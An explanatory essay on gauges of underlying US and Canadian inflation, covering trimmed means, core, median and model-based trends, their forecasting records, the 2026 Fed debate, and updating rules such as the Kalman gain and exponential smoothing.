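The cut-offs came from one period, but they can be refitted to another. Atkinson and colleagues did this with data from 1967 to 2009, which added the inflation surges of the early 1970s. The best cuts became smaller and almost equal, at 19% from the bottom and 20% from the top. In June 2026 this version was 2.6%, compared with 2.2% for the original.

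The new version ran about 0.4 percentage point higher than the original from 1967 to 1980 and was closer to the trend. But the original gave the better signal when inflation drifted down between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s. Neither version was calibrated on data from the years since 2009, and their typical monthly misses over that period were 0.068 and 0.070 percentage point, a difference too small to favor either. The Dallas economists recommend giving more weight to the new version while skewness is high. That advice is sensible, but the analyst still has to judge when skewness is high enough.

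In November 2026 the Boston Fed tried three other repairs, using 201 categories of spending:

- a bias-adjusted version, which keeps the Dallas figure and adds a correction based on current economic conditions
- an extended version, which fits the cut-offs to nearly 50 years of data
- a ten-year version, which fits them to the last ten years

Their September readings of 2.3% to 2.5% give little reason to think that old cut-offs explain most of the gap between the trimmed mean and core inflation. But the economists fitted the cut-offs to the centred 36-month average, which ended in March 2025, so the fitting period for even the ten-year version included almost no months when the new tariffs were raising prices.

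Other estimates of the bias are larger. Nomura (2026), an investment bank, put it at 0.48 percentage point. Correcting for that would raise the trimmed mean for April 2026 to 2.8%, closing about half the gap with that month's core inflation of 3.3%. Nomura and the Boston Fed disagree partly because their estimates cover different months, but the size of the correction also depends on how the economists model the bias.

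Employ America, a policy research group, objects to fitting the cut-offs. It argues that unequal cuts build a past pattern of prices into the gauge, and that removing 55% of spending makes the result too dependent on whichever categories fall in the narrow band that remains. Its researchers split the PCE index into 193 components and tried equal cuts that removed a total of 16%, 32%, 48% and 64% of spending. They preferred 16%, the same amount as the Cleveland Fed, because they thought lighter trims let through too much noise and heavier ones lose too much information.

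They also made a trimmed mean without housing. The two rent components make up more than 15.5% of the PCE index and follow market rents with a delay of about 18 months, so they can hold a trimmed mean steady while other prices are changing direction. The version without housing had risen by almost a percentage point by late 2020, when the Dallas measure was still slowing. It began to fall in August 2022, about half a year before the Dallas measure. In spring 2026 it had reached 3% and was still rising.

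This gauge has a better record at the two turning points, but the researchers chose its design after seeing both. They concede that a faster gauge is also noisier. In 2018 and 2019, when headline and core inflation were close to 2%, the version without housing ran about 0.3 percentage points lower, so they suggest that 1.7% on this gauge corresponds to the Fed's target. That calibration, too, is based on a past pattern of prices and could go out of date.

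Ocampo and colleagues found that trimmed means with many different cut-offs, including the official ones, follow the trend about equally well on average, but their readings in any given month span 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The Boston Fed's range of 0.2 point for September therefore probably understates the trimmed mean's uncertainty. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that policymakers publish a range from several good trims instead of picking one. Waller was more sceptical in July, when he said that alternative measures "are sensitive to how they are calculated", and he continued to focus on core.

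### Estimating the trend with a model

The trims and the median use one month of data at a time, so in the ten-item example they treat a 13% increase the same way whether the item jumps around every month or has been steady for ten years. A statistical model can also use the item's history.

The New York Fed's Multivariate Core Trend is a model of this type. It follows 17 sectors of the PCE index, such as housing and vehicles, and splits each sector's monthly inflation into four parts, as the New York Fed (2023) explains. In simplified form, inflation π in sector i and month t is

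π(i,t) = τ(c,t) + τ(i,t) + ε(c,t) + ε(i,t)

The two τ terms are trends. One is common to all the sectors and the other belongs to sector i alone. The two ε terms are temporary shocks, again one common and one for the sector. To get trend inflation for the whole economy, the economists discard the temporary shocks and average the trends, using each sector's share of spending as its weight:

Trend(t) = Σωᵢ[τ(c,t) + τ(i,t)]

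They set the weights ωᵢ of food, gasoline and utilities to zero, so in this respect the model also uses fixed exclusions.

No one observes the four parts separately, so the economists need assumptions to tell them apart. They assume that each trend follows a random walk, meaning this month's trend is last month's plus a random step up or down. A step doesn't fade, so it changes the best forecast for every later month. They also assume that temporary shocks disappear after a while, whatever their size and whichever prices they affect. If prices in one sector jump and then return to their usual pace, the model attributes most of the jump to a temporary shock. If the faster pace continues, or appears in many sectors at once, the model attributes more of it to the trend.

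The New York Fed's *Inflation Persistence* attributed the large swings of 2020 mostly to temporary shocks, often in single sectors, and found that the trend became dominant only in the autumn of 2021. If that is right, some of what core inflation picked up in April was noise, and the trimmed mean's signal in November was less late than it looks. However, the paper's model used later data, and no one could have confidently separated the trend from temporary shocks in April.

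A US government shutdown stopped the collection of many prices in October 2025. When collection resumed in November, some prices were recorded late in the month, during holiday discounts. The New York Fed's *Seeing Through the Shutdown’s Missing Inflation Data* (2026) describes how the bank's economists kept estimating the trend, since the model can handle missing months. Their estimate dropped sharply when the November CPI came out on December 18, then recovered when the December CPI came out on January 13. With all the data in, the trend was 2.83% for December, up from 2.55% for September.

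For almost four weeks, the model had treated part of a data-collection problem as a fall in the trend. The economists knew about the shutdown, so they removed the November figures, ran the model again and found the error. The formula contains no information about how statisticians collect prices, so an analyst who has that information can sometimes correct the model's reading.

Unlike a trimmed mean, the model comes with an uncertainty band. For June 2026, Continuum Economics reported an estimate of 2.8%, with a band from 2.4% to 3.2%. The Dallas Fed's original trimmed mean for that month, 2.2%, was below the band, while the recalibrated version, 2.6%, was inside it. This supports the view that the original was too low, but the evidence isn't fully independent because all three measures use much the same price data. The band also depends on the model's assumptions being right.

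### Canada tries several measures

The Bank of Canada has more experience than most central banks in using several filters at once. From 2001 to 2016 its main guide was CPIX, which removes eight fixed groups of items, including gasoline, mortgage interest, fruit and vegetables. In 2016 it replaced CPIX with CPI-trim, CPI-median and CPI-common. The last of these uses a model to estimate the movement that prices share. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *The Bank of Canada’s Communication Conundrum*, the bank had found that the new measures followed headline inflation more closely than CPIX did. It also considered them easy to explain, which the institute doubts. A follow-up study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Measures of Core Inflation in Canada* (2019), found that the three still did better than the alternatives on a range of criteria.

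After the pandemic, the Bank of Canada at times played down CPI-trim and CPI-median and discussed other measures to show how supply shocks were affecting prices. Its governor, Tiff Macklem, admitted in November 2026 that this had gone badly. BNN Bloomberg's *Macklem admits Bank of Canada offered mixed messaging on core inflation* (2026) reported that households were confused by hearing about inflation without food and gasoline, and that some investors felt the bank was "moving the inflation goalposts". Macklem also said the bank had been too slow to recognize how persistent inflation was and how widely it was spreading.

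The Bank of Canada has gone back to CPIX as its main guide and kept CPI-trim as a second measure, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of Canada Renewed Inflation Mandate Targets Two Percent Goal*. In January, the National Bank of Canada (2026), a commercial bank, had called for a measure with fixed exclusions because it would be simple and flexible, neither of which concerns accuracy. The 2016 and 2019 studies favoured the newer measures on accuracy, but they predate the pandemic and so couldn't test those measures in an inflation surge like that of 2021.

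Canada has a gap like the American one. In October 2026 headline CPI inflation was 3.09%, just above the Bank of Canada's target band of 1% to 3%. CPI-trim was 1.84% and CPI-median was 2.04%, according to Cloud Y (*Canada CPI Oct 2026*, 2026).

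## Whether the narrower figure predicts better

In both Canada and the United States, headline inflation was above the trimmed measures in the autumn of 2026, and officials wanted to know whether it would come down to meet them. The usual case for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The prices that a narrower figure leaves out are volatile.
2. Their movements don't last.
3. Therefore the narrower figure forecasts headline inflation better than the headline does.

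Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, argued in testimony to Congress in 2011 that core inflation predicts future total inflation better than current total inflation does. *Core Measures of Inflation as Predictors of Total Inflation* (Crone, Khettry and colleagues, 2011) tested this claim and found little support for it.

The first premise is true of energy but not of food. From August 1987 to October 2010, the monthly change in energy prices had a standard deviation more than ten times that of the total CPI. Food prices varied less than the total CPI, while clothing prices, which core inflation includes, varied more. Core CPI was still only 45% as volatile as the total, almost entirely because it excludes energy. Crone and colleagues found that an index that excludes only energy was less volatile than core.

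The second premise is harder to assess because a movement can fail to last in more than one way. Suppose core inflation is 2% and expensive fuel has pushed the headline to 3%. If fuel stays at its new price, it adds nothing to inflation next year, and the headline falls to 2%. If fuel returns to its old price, the headline falls to 1%, below core. If fuel keeps rising at the same pace, the headline stays at 3%. It also stays at 3% if fuel levels off but other businesses pass on their higher costs, since core then rises to 3%. Core is a good forecast only in the first case. Energy prices stopped returning to their earlier levels after 2002, as Mishkin acknowledged, so a forecaster can't assume that the second premise always holds.

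The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises hold, because a forecaster who has only the headline can still discount it. If inflation has averaged 2%, and in the past half of any departure from the average has disappeared within a year, the forecaster can turn a reading of 4% into a forecast of 3%. The narrower figure has to beat that discounted forecast, which is harder than beating the raw headline. Crone and colleagues found that, at every horizon they tried, assuming inflation would repeat its last twelve months did significantly worse than applying an estimated discount to the same headline data.

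### A test of how the gap closes

When a narrower figure differs from the headline, the gap can close because the headline moves, because the narrower figure moves, or because they meet somewhere in between. Only movement by the headline shows that the narrower figure was a good guide. Economists at the Dallas Fed tested for this with a regression, a method that finds the coefficients that best fit past data. In simplified form, it is

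H(t + h) − H(t) = a + b[C(t) − H(t)] + d[M(t) − H(t)] + recent changes + error

Here H is twelve-month headline inflation, C is core inflation and M is the trimmed mean, all in month t. The left side is the change in headline inflation over the next h months. The economists ran a separate regression for each horizon from 1 to 24 months. They included recent changes in all three measures to avoid attributing the effects of already visible momentum to the gaps.

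A coefficient of 1 on a gap means headline inflation typically moves all the way to that measure within h months. If core is 1 point below the headline and b is 1, the regression predicts the headline will fall by 1 point. A coefficient of 0 means the gap doesn't help predict the headline once the other terms are known. In the fuel example, the coefficient would be 1 if fuel stayed at its new price, 2 if fuel returned to its old price, and 0 if fuel kept climbing or core caught up.

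In April 2026, Atkinson and colleagues reported that the coefficient on the trimmed mean gap rose steadily with the horizon and was close to 1 after twelve months. The coefficient on the core gap was close to 0 at every horizon and not statistically significant. Because the two measures usually move together, core could still predict future inflation well by itself but add nothing to a regression that already includes the trimmed mean.

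The forecast depends heavily on the coefficients. If we ignore the constant and recent changes, coefficients of 1 on the trimmed mean gap and 0 on the core gap give a forecast that headline inflation will fall from 3.6% in September 2026 to 2.3% a year later. Swapping the two coefficients gives a forecast of 3.1%.

The Dallas economists repeated the test using only periods of positive skewness, when the longer tail of price changes was at the top. To find enough such periods, they went back to 1960, which meant using slightly broader spending categories. The result reversed, with headline inflation converging more reliably to core and the coefficients on the trimmed mean gap close to 0. Skewness was near zero over the year to February, so neither version of the test clearly applied. They concluded that the low trimmed mean might not be strong evidence that inflation was about to fall.

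The reversal rests on limited evidence. Positive skewness came with the inflation surges of 1974 and 2021 but also with the mild inflation of 2012, and twelve-month rates in neighbouring months share eleven months of data, so hundreds of monthly observations provide far fewer independent tests. If analysts distrust the trimmed mean whenever skewness is positive, they will also often set it aside when people most want to know whether the headline will come back down. A jump in fuel prices stretches the upper end of the distribution, which tends to produce positive skewness and push the headline above the trimmed mean at the same time.

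### Three forecasting records

The convergence test compares two narrower figures with each other. Other researchers have asked whether a narrower figure forecasts better than the headline figure, and by how much.

Crone and colleagues used inflation over the previous twelve months to forecast headline inflation over the following 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. They estimated each equation on 101 months of data, made a forecast, then moved the window forward a month and repeated this, so each forecast used only data from earlier months. The table gives the typical size of the errors from January 1996 to October 2010, in percentage points, measured by the root-mean-square error. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more.

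| Months ahead | CPI, forecast from headline | CPI, forecast from core | PCE, forecast from headline | PCE, forecast from core | PCE, forecast from trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.06 | 1.97 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 1.52 | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Core CPI predicted better than headline CPI at every horizon, but the difference was statistically significant only at 24 months, where core's error was 14% smaller. Core PCE, which the Fed relied on more, did slightly worse than headline PCE at 6 and 12 months and no better at 24. The trimmed mean's error at 24 months was 13% smaller than the headline's, but that difference wasn't significant. Fifteen years contain only about seven separate two-year periods, so a useful predictor could easily fall short of statistical significance. The advantage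 of a narrower figure is therefore uncertain, but these results don't rule it out.

Pincheira, Selaive and Nolazco (2016), in *The Evasive Predictive Ability of Core Inflation*, studied consumer prices in 33 countries from January 1994 to March 2015. For each country, they built one model that forecast headline inflation from its own history and another that also used core inflation. They tried 16 versions of the comparison, with different equations and estimation windows, at horizons from 1 to 24 months.

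In models fitted to the whole period, core inflation had significant predictive power one month ahead in nearly 80% of countries. When the models forecast months outside the data used to fit them, the share fell to 64% for at least one horizon and to 40% for horizons of 9 to 18 months, which matter most for interest rates. Even a statistically significant improvement can be too small to be useful. Adding core inflation reduced the forecast error by 5% or more in only about one country in five.

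The results behind the averages vary widely by country. With the best version of each model and a twelve-month horizon, adding core inflation cut the forecast error by 40% in Mexico, raised it by 36% in Turkey and made no difference in the United States. Pincheira and colleagues used the CPI throughout, so the American result doesn't test core PCE, but it also doesn't support the general claim that core inflation predicts headline inflation.

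The trimmed mean looks much better in the work of Ocampo and colleagues, who compared official PCE measures from 1970 to 2024. They checked each measure against the current trend, defined as the 36-month centred average of headline inflation, and the future trend, defined as headline inflation over the twelve months starting a year after the date of the reading.

| Target, 1970–2024 | Core error | Trimmed mean error | Median error |
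|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 1.47 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Future trend | 2.45 | 2.14 | 2.17 |

Core did worst at estimating both the current trend and the future trend. For the current trend, its error was 21% higher than the median's in 1970–1989 and 65% higher than the trimmed mean's in 2000–2024, the median and trimmed mean being the best measures in those respective periods. The gap was smaller for the future trend, where core's error over the full period was 14% higher than the trimmed mean's. All three measures predicted the future trend badly, with a typical error of more than 2 points, which is larger than the Fed's inflation target, although the average includes the 1970s, when inflation was much harder to forecast.

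### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the target. At any reading, half of the 36-month window is already in the past, so a gauge can match the centred average by smoothing recent months well, even if it can't predict the next year. This helps explain why the trimmed mean's lead over core is 32% on the current trend and only 14% on the future trend. In a 2023 draft, Ocampo and colleagues found that trimmed means tended to lag behind changes in the future trend, and that in surges, predictions based on trimmed means began to rise only after inflation had peaked. They concluded that trimmed means were best used to understand current inflation.

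The studies also use the narrower figures differently. Ocampo and colleagues took the published readings as they were, since officials quote them that way. Crone's team put the readings into a regression, which can correct a steady bias. If a gauge always reads half a point too low, the first method counts half a point of error every month, while the second adds the half point back. A reader who compares 2.3% directly with the Fed's 2% target needs the gauge to be accurate as published, but a forecaster with a model needs it to be accurate only after correction. The headline figure is more competitive after correction, because the regression discounts its noise too.

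The period matters at least as much. Crone and his co-authors reran their CPI comparison for January 1976 to August 1986 and found that the core measures never predicted significantly better than the headline and in several cases predicted significantly worse. In a 2001 study by Clark that they reviewed, the CPI without energy was the only alternative with significant predictive power at twelve months from 1967 to 2000. When Clark used only 1985 to 2000, all the alternatives had significant predictive power, and core had the least.

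In the Dallas Fed's own research, too, the most accurate gauge has changed over time. In August 2026, Atkinson and colleagues used each gauge's unadjusted reading as a forecast of headline inflation over the next twelve months and compared accuracy over successive five-year windows. The recalibrated trimmed mean, with its nearly equal cuts, generally did best until the mid-1980s, and the original did best from then until the mid-1990s. After 2000 the two trimmed means and core were about equally accurate, though core had recently moved ahead. An economist could therefore accurately cite the bank's research in support of the trimmed mean in April and core in August.

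Rankings can change even between versions of the same paper. An earlier version of *How Robust are Robust Measures of PCE Inflation?*, by Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith, compared 61 measures and found that core performed well when inflation was low and that the median consistently underperformed. In the later version, core came last in every period, including the mostly low-inflation years after 2000, and the median was nearly as good as the trimmed mean. Because the rankings are so sensitive to the design of the comparison, they are a weak basis for relying on one gauge.

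Policy can also hide a good predictor. Suppose core inflation perfectly forecasts what headline inflation will be in a year if the central bank leaves interest rates alone. When core is 3%, the bank raises rates enough to bring headline inflation to 2%. When core is 2%, it leaves rates alone. Headline inflation is 2% a year later in both cases, so a researcher who studies the record will find that core had no predictive power, even though the bank relied on it to keep inflation at 2%.

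This could make core look like a worse predictor than it is, because the Fed has paid more attention to core than to trimmed means and so has had more opportunity to offset the changes in inflation that core predicts. The effect should be strongest at horizons of a year or more, since interest rates take that long to work, but its size is hard to know. If it explained most of core's poor record, core should predict better where central banks concentrate on headline inflation, as Pincheira and colleagues say the European Central Bank and the Bank of England do. At twelve months, adding core cut the forecast error by 7% in the United Kingdom and 3% in Germany, but raised it by 6% in France. These results are too mixed to excuse core's poor record, and because no central bank reacts perfectly, a strong predictor should still have some visible relationship with later inflation.

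### The Federal Reserve's dispute in 2026

These studies became part of a public argument when Kevin Warsh was about to take over the Fed. According to Mena, Warsh said at his confirmation hearing in April 2026 that he preferred trimmed averages because he wanted the underlying rate, not one-time price changes caused by geopolitics or beef. The latest figures then suited a case for lower interest rates, because the trimmed mean had risen 2.3% over the twelve months to February, less than the 3.0% rise in core.

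The Dallas Fed, which publishes the trimmed mean, issued its warning about skewness the same month. Its economists, Atkinson and colleagues, examined the parts of core inflation and were hopeful that it would fall. Goods accounted for more than half of core's excess over 2%, and if tariffs had raised goods prices only once, that contribution would fade within about a year. Slower increases in rents and in portfolio management fees, which rise with stock prices, could each take off a couple of tenths of a point. Together these changes could bring core back to nearly 2% by 2027, so the economists didn't conclude that inflation was stuck at 3%. They stressed that each change was uncertain, and that prices of services other than housing had begun to rise faster.

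In late May, the trimmed mean for April came in at 2.3% again, while core rose to 3.3%. Tyler Atkinson of the Dallas Fed told Reuters that people should be cautious about taking too much optimism from the trimmed mean. Fed governor Lisa Cook said that core was "clearly moving in the wrong direction." Analysts at the bank Standard Chartered argued that the trimmed mean had historically predicted inflation less well than core. Their claim contradicts the main convergence test but fits core's more recent record.

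Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, objected for a different reason. He worried that Warsh's measure, the trimmed mean, "was picked for ex post reasons", meaning that someone had chosen it after seeing what it showed. This objection would stand even if the trimmed mean turned out to be right. Furman didn't think the measure was unreasonable, and he noted that the Cleveland Fed's median PCE inflation had also fallen, to 2.8%. But he wanted the Fed to study which measure gave the best signal, propose one and stick with it.

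By mid-July, according to Cloud Y, Fed task forces were due to evaluate the trimmed measures. Cloud Y asked why Warsh needed to wait for the task forces if the measures were so good. In August the Dallas Fed published its recalibrated trimmed mean, which suggested that the true inflation rate was between the original trimmed mean and core inflation.

Warsh's emphasis shifted during the summer. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole on August 28, he cited headline PCE inflation of 3.7% over twelve months and 4.1% over six, and said that 54% of the index's components were rising by more than 3% a year, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed Chair Warsh Says Inflation Must Be the Central Bank’s Main Focus*. He also mentioned CPI inflation of 3.4%. "None of these measures are perfect, but they all tell a similar story", he said, as quoted in RedState's *Warsh Makes 'Most Extensive' Comments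 on US Economy Since Becoming Fed Chair* (2026). The measures he cited pointed to inflation above 2%. The Dallas Fed's trimmed mean for July was also above 2%, but by much less, at 2.28%. The Fed raised interest rates in September.

In the latest figures, headline inflation rose from 3.6% in September to 3.8% in October, and core rose from 3.1% to 3.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Markets expected another quarter-point rate rise at the Fed's meeting on December 8 and 9, and Waller had signalled he could support a half-point rise.

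So far, core has been the closer guide. In February, headline inflation was 2.9%, core was 3.0% and the trimmed mean was 2.3%. Compared with October's 3.8%, core was 0.8 points too low and the trimmed mean was 1.5 points too low. Headline was 0.9 points too low, so core barely improved on it. This result is also partly luck, because much of the later increase came from an energy shock in March that nobody could have predicted from these figures.

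It is also too early to score the predictions fairly, because four of the twelve months in October's inflation rate had already passed by the end of February. The first twelve-month rate to cover only later months will be the one for February 2027. If the target is the centred trend instead, its value for February 2026 cannot be calculated until the price index for August 2027 is available.

By then the Fed's rate increases will have affected inflation. If the headline rate falls to 2.3%, supporters of the trimmed mean could say that it predicted the fall, and supporters of core could say that inflation fell because the Fed raised rates in response to high core inflation. It won't be possible to tell from the price data alone which of them is right.

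### Choosing a measure before seeing its reading

Furman's worry matters more because the forecasting record doesn't clearly favour one measure. Ocampo and colleagues found that their best trims reduced forecast error by at most 4% compared with the better of the official trimmed mean and median, a difference that wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Since equally good trims can give quite different readings in the same month, an official who wants a lower or higher number can usually find one with a respectable record.

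A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose several gauges are each correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.3 percentage point. A gauge chosen in advance has no bias. But if an official looks at k gauges and reports the lowest, the average reading is

T − 0.3 × m(k)

where T is the true trend and m(k) is the average distance, in standard deviations, by which the lowest of k such errors falls below zero. For two gauges m is 0.56, so the reported figure is about 0.17 point too low on average. For five gauges m is 1.16 and the figure is about 0.35 point too low. Actual gauges share most of their data, so their errors are similar and the bias would be smaller, but it would still point in the direction that the official preferred.

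This can happen without bad faith. Every gauge has good arguments for it, and people may find those arguments more convincing when they like the reading. Listeners can't easily tell whether the argument or the reading came first. If the central bank names its gauge in advance, listeners don't have to guess, and they can see how often the gauge is wrong.

Anyone who chooses a gauge in advance has to accept its readings even when they are inconvenient. In 2018 and 2019 the trimmed mean was noticeably higher than core, which was falling. Kramer, in *Why Is Trimmed Mean PCE Kevin Warsh's Preferred Inflation Gauge?*, notes that a Fed guided by the trimmed mean might have been less willing to cut interest rates in 2019. The measure therefore doesn't always favour lower rates, which counts against calling it a trick. But someone who prefers it in 2026 should be prepared to say that it was also the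 better guide in 2019.

Committing to one inflation measure has a serious drawback, because the measure can stop working, as the Dallas trimmed mean did in 2021. But switching measures can confuse the public, as the Bank of Canada learned. A central bank has to be able to change its measure without appearing to pick the one that gives the result it wants.

One approach is to state in advance what would justify a change. The Dallas Fed could announce, for example, that it will give more weight to the recalibrated version whenever average skewness over twelve months is above a certain level. People could check whether that condition was met before they knew where inflation was heading. The rule would apply whether or not the result was welcome, though it would not be completely independent of the reading, because skewness helps determine how far the trimmed mean is from headline inflation.

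The August update did some of this. Atkinson and colleagues tied their recommendation to elevated skewness and reported the old and new versions side by side, so readers could see how the number changed. They also chose the new cut-offs without using the data after June 2009, then checked the result against that data. This guards against overfitting, where a formula matches accidents in the data used to design it and then does worse on new data.

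The check was weaker than it looks because the held-back years, which ran to November 2025, included the 2021 surge that the economists say led them to reconsider the cut-offs. They didn't fit the new version to those years, but they already knew what had gone wrong in them. Data from after August 2026 will give a stricter test of whether the change improves the gauge.

A central bank could also avoid choosing a single gauge, which is attractive when gauges disagree, as they did before the surge. Between March 2020 and February 2021, median inflation fell from 2.5% to 2.0%, the trimmed mean was almost flat and core rose from 1.5% to 1.8%. Someone free to choose among the three could have reported falling, steady or rising underlying inflation just as the surge began, with headline inflation passing 2% the next month. Ocampo and colleagues found that the range of readings from many trims that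 performed almost equally well was already edging up by February 2021. Over the whole period, the middle of such a range followed the trend with an error 15% smaller than that of the best single trim. But they chose the trims using the same years on which they scored them, so a range that a central bank fixed today would probably do somewhat less well.

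## How far a single reading should move an estimate

A central bank that has chosen its inflation measures still has to decide how far to revise its estimate when a new reading comes out. Suppose its economists think underlying inflation is 2.5%, and the next headline reading is 3.5%. Moving their estimate to 3.5% would treat the reading as free of noise, while staying at 2.5% would treat it as uninformative. The best estimate is usually somewhere in between, and a short formula gives it.

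### The updating rule

The rule is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the surprise. K is the updating weight, the fraction of the surprise by which the estimate should move.

To find the best K, let T be the true underlying rate, m the old estimate and y the reading. The rule makes the new estimate a weighted average, (1 − K)m + Ky, so its error is

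(1 − K)(m − T) + K(y − T)

Let P be the variance of the old estimate's error, which statisticians call the prior variance, and let R be the variance of the noise in the reading. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the new error is

V = (1 − K)²P + K²R

A higher K shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. V is smallest when (1 − K)P = KR, which gives

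K = P / (P + R)

With this K, V equals (1 − K)P, so the new estimate is more accurate than the old one. The textbook chapter *The Kalman Filter* gives the same formulas and calls K the Kalman gain.

Suppose the economists' estimate of 2.5% has a standard deviation of 0.3 point, and the noise in headline inflation has a standard deviation of 0.9. Then the weight on a headline reading is K = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.1, and a reading of 3.5% moves the estimate to 2.6%. If they instead get a core reading of 3.2%, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, K is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, and the estimate moves to 2.85%. The core reading is closer to the original estimate but moves it three and a half times as far because it is less noisy.

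K also depends on how sure the economists were beforehand. The same core reading should move their 2.5% estimate only to 2.57% if that estimate had a standard deviation of 0.1, but to 3.06% if the standard deviation was 0.6. Two officials who agree about the quality of a reading can therefore be right to react to it differently.

The formula gives the same K whether a reading is above or below the estimate. A headline reading of 1.5% should lower the estimate to 2.4%, just as 3.5% raised it to 2.6%. In the Atlanta Fed's *Core cuts both ways* (2011), the bank's economists, who had declined to blame monetary policy for a run-up in fuel prices, expected cheaper fuel to produce some very low headline readings. They predicted that they would cite core inflation as a reason to discount those too. An official who discounts only the high readings will end up with an estimate that is too low.

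### Two readings with overlapping errors

Suppose the headline and core readings arrive together. If their errors are independent, the economists can apply the rule twice. The core reading moves the estimate to 2.85% and reduces its variance to 0.045. For the headline reading, K is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.81), or about 0.05, and the estimate becomes 2.88%.

By the gap formula, headline inflation equals core inflation plus w(E − C), the contribution of food and energy. If that contribution is noise unrelated to both the trend and core's own error, someone who already has the core reading learns nothing about the trend from the headline, and the estimate should stay at 2.85%.

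The difference between 2.85% and 2.88% is tiny because the headline is so noisy. Double counting does more damage when the duplicated reading looks precise. Suppose the economists consult four gauges that all read 3.2%, each with noise of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the estimate should be 3.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If all four gauges share exactly the same error, they amount to one reading, and the estimate should be 2.85%, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Economists who report 3.06% in that case will believe their typical error is 0.13 when it is really 0.25, which is larger than the 0.21 they would have had with one gauge.

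Partial overlap is harder to handle. *Signal Extraction in the Case of a Random Walk Observed with Error* gives a general formula for combining several readings, but the analyst has to know how their errors vary together. Whether headline inflation adds anything to core, for example, depends on how energy shocks affect other prices. If an energy shock temporarily raises core inflation too, because airlines and delivery firms pass on their fuel costs, a high headline reading is a sign that core is too high. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, a core reading of 3.2% and a headline reading of 4.5% should give an estimate of 2.78%, lower than core alone would give. If expensive energy instead holds down other prices, as Bullard argued, a high headline reading is a reason to raise the estimate.

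People tend to count overlapping evidence more than once even when they know exactly how it overlaps. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. In one round, four computers produced equally reliable signals of 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these numbers, whose average is 7.75. Another group saw 12 and then the average of 12 with each of the other signals, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original numbers with simple arithmetic, so their best answer was also 7.75. If they averaged the numbers they saw, they got 9.88, because every number included the 12.

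Enke and Zimmermann report that the median participant in the second group went 68% of the way from the right answer to the one produced by double-counting, compared with 5% in the first group. Higher pay barely reduced the error. It almost disappeared when participants had only two pieces of information to combine, and most participants also answered correctly when they worked with both versions of the task. They could do the arithmetic, so their main difficulty was noticing the overlap.

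The true number in that round was 10, so the people who double counted came closer to it. Double counting moves estimates too far toward whatever the shared source shows, whether that is up or down, and sometimes the source is right.

Inflation gauges overlap in much the same way, so when three of them agree, an analyst should check how many separate sets of prices they use before treating them as three independent pieces of evidence.

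### A trend that drifts

So far we have assumed that the underlying rate is constant. If it were, each reading should get less weight than the one before. In the core example, K would be 1/2 for the first reading, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third, and after many years new data would barely change the estimate.

Underlying inflation does move, so old readings go out of date. The standard way to allow for this is to assume, as the New York Fed's model does, that the trend takes a random step between readings. Let q be the variance of that step divided by the variance of the noise, and let p be the variance of the estimate just before a reading, also divided by the variance of the noise. The updating weight is then

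K = p / (1 + p)

A reading reduces p to p / (1 + p), and the trend's next step adds q. Eventually the two effects balance, so that

p = p / (1 + p) + q

Multiplying out gives p² − qp − q = 0, and the positive solution is

p = (q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

If q is 0.1, p is about 0.37 and K about 0.27. K no longer shrinks toward zero, because the estimate loses as much accuracy between readings as each reading restores.

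Applying a constant K to each new reading is the same as taking a weighted average of all readings so far. With K = 0.27, the latest reading has a weight of 27%, the one before it 20%, the one before that 14%, and so on. Forecasters call this exponential smoothing. According to the review *Exponential smoothing*, Charles Holt developed versions of it in the 1950s. Milton Friedman used the same kind of weighting in 1957 to estimate a person's permanent income from current and past income.

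In 1960 the economist John Muth showed that these weights are the best possible when a series follows the model above, with a trend that takes random steps and noise that lasts one period. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, showed that this result was already a special case of theorems in Herman Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. In this model the estimate of today's trend is also the best forecast for every future period, because the trend's next steps are as likely to be down as up.

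An ordinary moving average gives equal weight to the readings in its window and none to older ones. A window of n readings is comparable to exponential smoothing with K = 2 / (n + 1), because the data in both then have the same average age. Calculating q from this K shows what someone who chooses that window is assuming about the trend.

| Months averaged | Comparable K | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
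| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.028 |
| 18 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

Someone who prefers a three-month inflation rate to a twelve-month rate is assuming a value of q about 18 times as large. Fortune's *Why the Fed is often slow late and wrong in reading inflation* (2026) argued for shorter windows and quoted Paul Krugman, who thinks a year is too long a lag when the economy is in turmoil. But a Federal Reserve Board study found that headline PCE inflation was most useful for predicting inflation or tracking its trend when averaged over about 18 months or more. Even the Dallas Fed's trimmed mean did best when averaged over 15 months.

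Turmoil is a good reason for a shorter window only if it makes the trend less stable by more than it increases the noise, which it doesn't always do. *Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) estimated the trend's instability and the noise for quarterly US consumer price inflation from 1947 to 2012. Around 2010, after the financial crisis, the noise was about as large as at any time in the period, and q, the signal-to-noise ratio, was very low by historical standards, so the right response was a longer window.

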